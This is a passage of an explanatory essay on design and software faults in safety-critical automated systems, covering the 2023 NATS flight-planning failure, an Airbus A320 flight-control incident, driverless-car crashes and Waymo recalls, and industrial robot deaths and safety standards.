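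The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises their conclusion: Boeing started the chain of events, but the disaster needed the other factors too. That is true of the first crash in that a correctly calibrated sensor would have prevented it. But the design looks much more important after the second crash, which happened within five months and involved a different airline, crew and sensor.

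In 2026 a routine cockpit software update for the Boeing 737 MAX introduced a fault that can affect the automatic guidance when a crew changes its planned path after abandoning a landing. Pilots may then have to fly manually without some autopilot functions. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decided that this was not a flight-safety problem because pilots keep full control and receive clear indications, according to Asianet Newsable's *Boeing 737 MAX Software Glitch Does Not Pose In-Flight Safety Issue*. Some industry officials were less sure, since the extra work would fall on crews already busy at low altitude. Southwest and United asked Boeing for new aircraft with the earlier software.

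### The British air traffic failure of August 2023

Shutting down destroyed Ariane 501 because a rocket cannot stop safely in flight. Air traffic control can safely cope with a shutdown, because controllers can hold aircraft on the ground while they keep handling those already in the air. On 28 August 2023 a British flight-planning system shut down as its designers intended. No accident followed, but hundreds of thousands of people missed their flights or arrived late.

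The system belonged to NATS, the company that manages most British airspace. It took each flight plan, worked out which part of the route lay in British airspace and sent that part to controllers. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a Los Angeles to Paris flight plan that complied with international rules.

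A flight plan lists waypoints, which are positions with short codes. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. Before the plan reached Britain, the European agency Eurocontrol added waypoints to it, as it routinely does. The British software found where the flight would enter British airspace and then looked for the exit. It accepted a waypoint as the exit only if the airline's original plan also contained it, so it rejected the first two candidates. The third was Deauville in France, coded DVL. The original plan contained a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place, so the aircraft seemed to leave British airspace long before entering it.

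Since this was impossible, the main system disconnected itself to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself for the same reason, within about 20 seconds of when the plan first arrived. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

NATS had foreseen duplicate codes and had told its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, that the software must handle them. Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the coding was more complex than expected and that the necessary logic was missed. The fault was therefore an execution error. Much as on Ariane 4, it had gone unnoticed because the system had a good record, having processed more than 15 million plans without meeting the rare combination that made it fail. That combination required two waypoints with the same code,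 one on each side of British airspace, and an exit point missing from the original plan.

NATS and Frequentis Comsoft argued that nobody could reasonably have identified this flight's circumstances in advance. The panel replied that it would have expected both companies to test whether the code did what the specification required. The panel has the better argument, because testers only needed to try a function that the specification already named, which did not require predicting this particular flight.

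With the automatic system down, staff entered flight data by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 on a typical busy day. NATS and Eurocontrol limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and had cut the limit to 30 by 13:00.

Engineers took hours to restore the system because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue. Each time they reconnected the queue, it resent the plan and the system stopped again. They contacted the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, more than four hours after the failure began, and by its own estimate the supplier then found a solution within 30 minutes. The last flight restrictions ended at 18:03.

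More than 700,000 people were affected. Aviation News reports official estimates of 300,000 people with cancelled flights, 95,000 with delays of over three hours and another 300,000 with shorter delays. The panel estimated the cost to airlines at about £65 million and the total cost at probably £75 million to £100 million, though it could not accurately measure the losses of passengers and others.

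Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. The risk may have risen, but it probably stayed low, because controllers had up to four hours of stored flight data when the system stopped. Staff used their limited capacity mainly to update the details of aircraft already in the air, and the restrictions kept the number of flights to what they could manage.

The remaining dispute is whether the system needed to stop completely. NATS argued that the software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many, so skipping the faulty one was not practical. Frequentis Comsoft added that setting a plan aside could corrupt later messages that updated it. These are reasonable arguments for stopping the main system, but they do little to justify then giving the backup the same plan. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have ruled this out. Both companies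 said the backup was mainly meant for hardware and connection failures, the same reasoning that had left Ariane without a working guidance unit.

The panel asked NATS to review which systems should have backups that run different software. NATS already has such backups for its most safety-critical systems, including radar and radio communication with aircraft, but regards the cost of developing and checking the extra software as a major obstacle elsewhere. Neither company knew of any other air traffic service that uses such backups for flight plans.

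### The Airbus A320 action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. These details come from the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). France's air accident investigators, the BEA, report in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the nose dropped for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. They think this probably happened during a switch between elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

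Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The European regulator, EASA, issued an emergency order the same day. It required airlines to replace or modify every L104 computer to match the earlier version, L103+, before the aircraft's next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. A few days later, fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

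EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, keeps the ban on L104 but allows airlines to fit other approved versions. It warns that in the worst case the elevator could move without a command and stress the aircraft more than its structure can bear.

A software update can worsen the effect of radiation striking a computer, although it cannot make a strike more likely. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single high-energy particle can turn a 0 in a computer's memory into a 1, or the reverse. Designers usually protect an aircraft by having several computers perform the same calculation and outvote one that disagrees. Software can add a second layer of protection. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team stored three copies of all critical data, one of them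 with every 0 and 1 reversed, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a new function that the software did not protect well enough and other computers did not cross-check, but he acknowledges that outsiders can only guess.

If Airbus's explanation is right, the problem was weak protection against corrupted data rather than an error in the program's calculations. It was still a design mistake, because engineers and regulators had known for years about the danger from such particles. The newer software probably introduced the weakness, since regulators let aircraft return to the earlier version, L103+.

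The public evidence does not yet confirm that explanation. The NTSB's preliminary text names a "concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, and EASA's directive refers to a malfunction of the computer. Neither mentions radiation. Returning to L103+ would remove the fault whether it was an ordinary coding mistake in L104 or a weakness in its protection, so the return does not show which it was.

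Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point out that the French investigators named a switch between computers, not radiation, as the cause. The two explanations are compatible, since corrupted data in one computer could have caused the switch to the other. Thales has examined the computers with NTSB investigators present. The NTSB's inquiry was still open in May 2026, when Daniels wrote.

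## Driverless cars that misjudge the road

Driverless cars are much more likely than rockets or aircraft to meet something their designers did not plan for. They have to deal with pedestrians, roadworks and school buses, while rockets and aircraft mostly follow planned routes through controlled airspace.

An automated driving system first collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its software picks out objects in the data and sorts them into classes such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. It then predicts where each object will go and chooses a path and speed that avoid them all, obey traffic rules and bring the car closer to its destination. Designers can make a mistake about the task at every step. They may leave some kind of object out of the classes, assume that everything in a class moves the same way, or rank the aims of driving in the wrong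 order. Developers train much of this software on examples instead of writing it as rules, so investigators often cannot trace the mistake to one line of code.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles an hour. Hard braking from that speed takes only about 30 metres.

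The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Even classifying her correctly might not have saved her, because the software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, as she did.

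Each time the class changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. A single position doesn't show which way somebody is moving. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person covers almost 8 metres, about the width of two lanes, in 5.6 seconds. Her full record of positions would have shown her steadily approaching the car's path, but the software kept treating her as a new object.

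The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency action because it worried about false alarms, and relied on a human operator to step in. Even after the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, hard braking a second earlier would not quite have stopped the car in time but would have cut its speed by more than half.

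The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving, which left the operator as the only other protection. The software's assumption about crosswalks was also a scope error, which Uber could have found by watching pedestrians on any busy street.

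### A person under the car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

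Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report of January 2024 includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. Cruise's designers wanted the car to move out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible after a scrape with another vehicle. One camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify them as part of a person.

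Cruise's car misclassified the event and then followed a rule written for a different one. A rule that kept the car still whenever it hit something it could not identify would have protected the pedestrian despite this error, but it would also have made the car block a lane more often.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise's staff had failed to tell regulators clearly that the car had dragged the woman. This finding is a reason to read recall filings with some caution, because the manufacturer writes them.

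### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading operator of driverless taxis in the United States. It has repeatedly filed software recalls, formal notices to NHTSA that software has a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars and can update them itself, so it has sometimes finished a repair before filing the recall.

Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions two early recalls, one over the predicted movement of a towed vehicle and one over poles. According to Waymo's account of the first, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. The software mispredicted the pickup's movement, and a Waymo car hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

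The table lists the recalls since then. It draws on Waymo's filings with NHTSA and, for November 2026, on press reports of the filings.

| Recall filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Events described | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | Update, November–December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Update, 5–17 November 2025 |
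| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 empty car entered floodwater | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | Update, 16–29 June |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents, no collisions | In development; no freeway driving meanwhile |
| November 2026 | Moved off after an officer had signalled to stop | 4,488 | 1 collision | Update, mid-September to 6 November |

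The number of vehicles affected depends more on the size of the fleet than on how serious the defect is, because every car with the software has the fault.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) contains Waymo's account of its cars' collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions, and Waymo told it about nine more. Waymo attributed them to the way its system detected the barrier or responded to it. A detection error could be a sensor missing a thin chain, and a response error could be a car detecting a closed gate but still choosing the wrong path. Waymo finished the software update on 26 December 2024 but did not decide on a recall until the following May.

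### How an update made cars pass school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation.

Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If a car judged that it was holding up one of these priority vehicles, it would move. The rule had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a changed method for predicting what other road users intended to do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. The fault then worked as follows:

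1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. The new prediction method led the software to conclude that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The rule against impeding priority vehicles took precedence over waiting.
4. The car drove on past the bus.

Waymo has not published the details of the new method, but invented figures show how two reasonable parts can cause a fault together. Suppose the rule makes a car move when it calculates at least a 30 per cent chance that a bus is about to pull out. The old method gives a stopped school bus a 10 per cent chance, so the car waits. The new method is better at predicting when buses in general will leave their stops, but it gives this bus a 40 per cent chance. The car therefore drives on, although nobody has changed the rule. Testers who examined the two parts separately would see better predictions and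 an unchanged rule. To find the fault, they would have to run the complete system beside a stopped school bus and check whether the car waits.

This regression is also a scope error, because the designers had ranked making way for another vehicle above waiting for a school bus, which is the wrong order when the two conflict. Waymo's repair reversed that order, so the car now waits. This is better than adjusting the predictions, because the car will still wait if a future version predicts badly.

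### Whether the school-bus repair worked

The August release cannot explain every case, because the reports began months earlier. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six incidents in Atlanta since May. Waymo's filing dates the first known event caused by the fault to 22 September. According to the filing, engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some had done so before.

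Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. By 1 December the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Even if all 12 were in Austin, the fault would not explain eight of that district's cases.

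The twentieth citation also came after Waymo finished the update on 17 November. Three days after the update, the district asked Waymo to stop driving near its schools while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, according to the district. In one recording, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. The district wrote in its letter that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", as quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

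NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, even though it had the updated software. The car, which was empty, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

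A person gave the wrong answer, but Waymo had designed the system so that one mistaken answer could override a correct decision to stop. Changing the rule about priority vehicles would not have prevented this. Five human drivers also passed the bus, including one who followed the Waymo car.

NHTSA announced in November 2026 that it was examining whether Waymo's repair was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

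The repair may have fixed the original fault, even though most incidents came after it. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year had passed since the repair, so even a lower rate of incidents could produce a larger total. Some later incidents also had a different immediate cause, as in January. But a car that passes a school bus endangers children whatever the cause, and the repair did not stop Waymo's cars from doing it. The months without citations are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires somebody to have recorded the offence.

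### Flooded roads and freeway construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but only slowed down. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

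Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This avoids the hazard without correcting the cars' faulty response to flooding, and it depends on knowing where a flood is likely. In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a final repair.

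Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations accounted for closures.

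On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS that his car sped up among construction signs and lights, and that police chased it (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The two mistakes need different repairs. Better detection may help a car that does not recognise a row of cones as a closure, but it will not help one that recognises the closure and still swerves through the cones because it treats a slow lorry as the greater danger.

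The June update addressed both possibilities. It improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also expanded how much remote assistants could help a car that had entered a zone. Remote help is less useful on a freeway than in town. Andrew Hawkins of The Verge points to the delay in communication at 70 miles an hour in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). A car at that speed travels about 31 metres a second, so it may have passed the cones before a remote assistant has read its request.

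Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before its whole fleet had the update. Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

### Closed lanes, hand signals and California's ban

The freeway incidents resumed in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that recall filing 26E086 lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

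California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the ban six days later. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and one that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. According to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over incidents in May.

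News reports differ on when the cars entered the Burlingame closure. *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, puts all three there on 5 November. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* describes a single car entering a construction zone that day, and the filing lists three incidents on 9 November. One car may have entered on the 5th and three on the 9th, or the Burlingame cars may belong to the earlier group of eight. The filing's total is 11 in either case, but the correct dates would show how quickly Waymo's cars repeated the mistake.

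Waymo then stopped all its driverless freeway trips, which it had been offering in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Hawkins told KJZZ on 23 November that Waymo had already updated its fleet to address the freeway problems. But in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo itself says that the closed-lane repair is unfinished and that only the other recall's update is complete. The DMV will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo's cars were still off the freeways in late November, except for tests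 with a specialist behind the wheel.

Roadworks are common on freeways, though Waymo attributes the closed-lane incidents to "unusual circumstances". The company may still show that they had a different cause from the May incidents. Since two fixes had already been attempted, the DMV had good reason to demand evidence before cars returned to the road, rather than accept another update as proof.

The other November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May 2026 in which a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The Straits Times also reports that the car followed the officer's directions until its view of the officer was blocked.

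The order to stop still applied after the officer disappeared from view, but the software apparently treated it as applying only while the officer was visible. Uber's software made a comparable mistake in 2018 when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, which it still needed and could no longer get from the car's sensors.

### What the crash figures can show

The available figures strongly suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, despite the company's recalls. In June 2026 Waymo claimed that its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives similar figures from six months earlier. NPR adds that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the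 claim that the cars are safer. These analyses may not be independent of each other, because Ars Technica has republished articles from the newsletter.

The most detailed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities. They adjusted for where in each city the cars drove and for minor crashes that people do not report. They found that the driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

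Waymo employs the researchers and has an obvious interest in the result, but American companies must report such crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check Waymo's side of the comparison. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. But its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road.

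Waymo's cars have driven much further since the study. NHTSA put the total at 100 million miles in July 2025, growing by about two million a week. At that pace, the total would have reached about 240 million by November 2026, still too few to compare deaths with much confidence.

Kusano and colleagues compared driving on surface streets, and their data end ten months before Waymo opened freeways to the public, so their result is little evidence of how the cars handle cones at freeway speed. The miles also come from many versions of the software. The version that caused the school-bus fault was in wide use for only about two months, and the good record of earlier versions did not prevent that fault.

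Such a fault may not show up in injury rates. Between 25 September and 14 November 2025, Waymo's cars drove roughly 14 million miles and received the 12 citations linked to the fault, about one for every 1.2 million miles. The fault exposed children to moving cars that should have been stopped, but nobody was hurt, so it added nothing to the injury figures.

Even a disaster could barely change the average crash rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a year human drivers have 400 injury crashes per 100 million miles and driverless cars have 100 over the same distance, which is 75 per cent fewer. An overnight update then introduces a fault, and the next morning ten driverless cars in different cities each injure a child. Their total for the year rises to 110, and the company can still truthfully claim 72.5 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

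Driverless cars that share software can all acquire the same new fault overnight. Human drivers do not, though they sometimes copy one another's mistakes, as the drivers in Austin may have done. In Phoenix, the second car repeated the first car's mistake with the towed pickup because both had the same software and nobody had yet repaired it. One advantage of shared software is that a successful repair reaches every car within days, while nobody can correct thousands of careless drivers at once.

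A comparison with human drivers can also leave out how cautiously a driver chooses to drive before a hazard appears. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6. It calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. That calculation starts from the moment the child came into view, but NHTSA is investigating whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously because it was near a school at drop-off time.

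## Robots that work close to people

Designers of industrial robots usually assume that nobody is within the robot's reach, whereas a driverless car has to be designed for people in its path. *Working Safely with Robot Workers*, a 2016 review by Murashov, Hearl and Howard, notes that most industrial robots cannot sense their surroundings (Murashov et al.). A fence normally keeps people out, but if somebody enters while the robot has power, the program carries on as before.

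### Movement in a space assumed to be empty

In January 1979 a robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes the case as the country's first robot-related death but does not name him. The robot's arm, which fetched parts, struck him and kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes.

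As far as this short account shows, the software did what its designers intended. The robot went on fetching parts for half an hour, so it probably had not broken down generally, although a fault could still have caused the movement that hit the man. The mistake was more likely a scope error, in which the designers assumed that the space was empty and the robot apparently could not detect that someone had entered it.

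Other workers have died when a robot that was standing still began to move. A robot that is waiting for a signal can look the same as one that has no power. Suppose an arm waits for a light sensor to detect a part in a tray. A part jams, so the arm stops. A worker reaches in and frees the part, which drops into the tray, where the sensor detects it. The arm then swings towards the tray at 2 metres a second. If the worker's head is half a metre from the arm, the arm reaches it in a quarter of a second, about as long as a person needs to begin to react. The sensor and the program have both worked correctly, but the designer assumed that the arm could move safely whenever a part was in the tray.

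Layne summarises several investigations of similar deaths. In one, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the worker. In another, a moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools. A third worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it reactivated. According to eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), the raised forks came down on him. He was a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling company.

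The robots in these cases still had power. The standard precaution is lockout, in which workers cut the power and padlock the switch before they enter the robot's work area. Skipping lockout is a mistake, but a foreseeable one, because clearing a jam may take seconds and a full shutdown much longer.

The same kind of accident still happens. In June 2025, an agency worker operating a welding line at a vehicle-parts or similar factory in Japan leaned in to check the equipment. A transfer robot trapped the worker against the frame that holds parts for welding. The worker never regained consciousness and died on 7 January 2026, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), an official notice of deaths at work. The notice is only a few lines long and mentions no malfunction, but it does not rule one out.

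### The worker and the box

On 7 November 2023 a robot crushed a man against a conveyor belt at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. He died of head and chest injuries.

In one of the first reports, the Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency and the police, wrote that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. A day later, an unnamed police official told the Associated Press that it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box" (Kim, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*). Security video indicated that the man had moved near the robot carrying a box, which probably triggered it.

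Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local police station, said the machine had no advanced artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets (CBS News, *Industrial robot crushes worker to death*, 2023). Police thought human error was more likely than a problem with the machine, but were still checking for technical defects. They do not appear to have published a final finding.

If the second account is right, the sensor correctly detected a box and the program handled it as intended. The mistake was to assume that no person would be holding a box. A separate check for people might have saved him, but better recognition of boxes would not have. "Human error" is also an incomplete explanation, because somebody has to test a robot's sensors and may well do so by holding a box in front of them. Investigators would need to know whether the robot could have run at low speed during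 the test, and whether anything should have stopped it when he came within reach.

### How many workers robots kill and injure

Layne looked for deaths involving robots in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a US register compiled from death certificates, official investigations and news reports. The register had no code for robots, so he searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton". He then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved, which left 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017.

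In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot was described as hitting or pressing on the worker while moving under its own power. Only seven deaths involved mobile robots. Maintenance was under way in at least 24 cases, or 59 per cent. The kind of maintenance was recorded in 17 cases, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault, which require people to go where the designers assumed nobody would be.

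The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42 per cent in the first 13 years to 73 per cent in the next 13. The descriptions also became longer and more detailed, which may explain the rise even if maintenance did not become more dangerous. The number of deaths rose only from 19 to 22, although robots became much more common. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, but Layne did not calculate it.

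Layne thinks that his search probably missed some deaths, because a description might say "manipulator" instead of "robot". His employer, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), had earlier counted 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That count is about 50% higher than Layne's, even though it covers a shorter period, which shows how much the total depends on what researchers count as a robot. Word searches can also return irrelevant cases. The results for "robot" in *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, include an employee who died of natural causes.

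Non-fatal injuries are far more common than deaths. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims in the state's insurance records. About 85 per cent involved no more than a week off work, and only one led to a death benefit. Six workers were left permanently unable to work, and their claims made up about half the total cost.

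Many of these injuries had nothing to do with software. The robot had no power in 202 of the claims, so it could not have moved by itself. Some workers strained their backs lifting robot parts, or tripped and fell. About 58 per cent of claims involved contact with an object or equipment, but these include cases in which a person walked into a robot.

The number of claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. That is possible, but they did not calculate claims per robot or per nearby worker. Ohio lost a large share of its factory jobs during the same period, and the study's last year was 2020, when the pandemic closed many workplaces.

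In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues examined 77 robot accidents from federal reports of severe injuries between 2015 and 2022, 54 of which involved stationary robots. They recommend guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, and designs that reduce finger amputations after contact. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. None of these studies measured how many injuries began with a programming mistake.

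### What robot safety standards require

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, including its tools, fences and controls. This division matters because an otherwise harmless arm can be deadly when it holds a blade. The American standard, R15.06, has followed ISO 10218 since 2012, and a separate one, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots.

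These standards require the companies that build and install robots to assess and reduce the hazards. If a robot is fenced, an interlock stops it when somebody opens the gate. Closing the gate must not restart the robot. Somebody has to reset it from outside the fence after checking that nobody is inside. When a technician has to work inside with the power on, the robot normally moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the technician holds a switch in its middle position.

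A robot can also work without a fence if it stops before a person reaches it. The required distance depends on how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot has stopped. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second, needs 0.1 seconds to detect somebody, then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to brake. Engineers commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. The minimum distance is then

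(1.6 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.1) + 0.2 = 1.1 metres

before adding a margin for errors in the sensor. If the robot carries a heavier load and takes a second longer to stop, the person's part of the sum alone grows by 1.6 metres. The calculation is therefore valid only for the loads and speeds that the engineers considered.

Another method allows contact but limits the robot's force and pressure to levels that should not injure the body part it touches. Such robots usually have to be light or slow, which restricts the work they can do.

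The standards were written mainly for factories, and Suresh and colleagues call for new ones for service industries. The OSHA technical manual on robots mentions that they are now appearing in settings such as restaurants, farms and deliveries. A restaurant cannot train its customers in robot safety the way a factory can train everyone who goes near a robot.

### Robots that must keep their balance

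All these methods depend on a stopped robot being safer than a moving one. When an ordinary industrial arm loses power, brakes lock its joints in place. A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright because its motors keep making small corrections, so it falls if somebody cuts the power.

A falling robot can injure someone. If a rigid body 1.7 metres tall topples from standing, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot may fold at the knees and land more slowly, but it can weigh as much as an adult. Pressing the emergency stop to protect one person could therefore make the robot fall on another, such as a child standing beside it.

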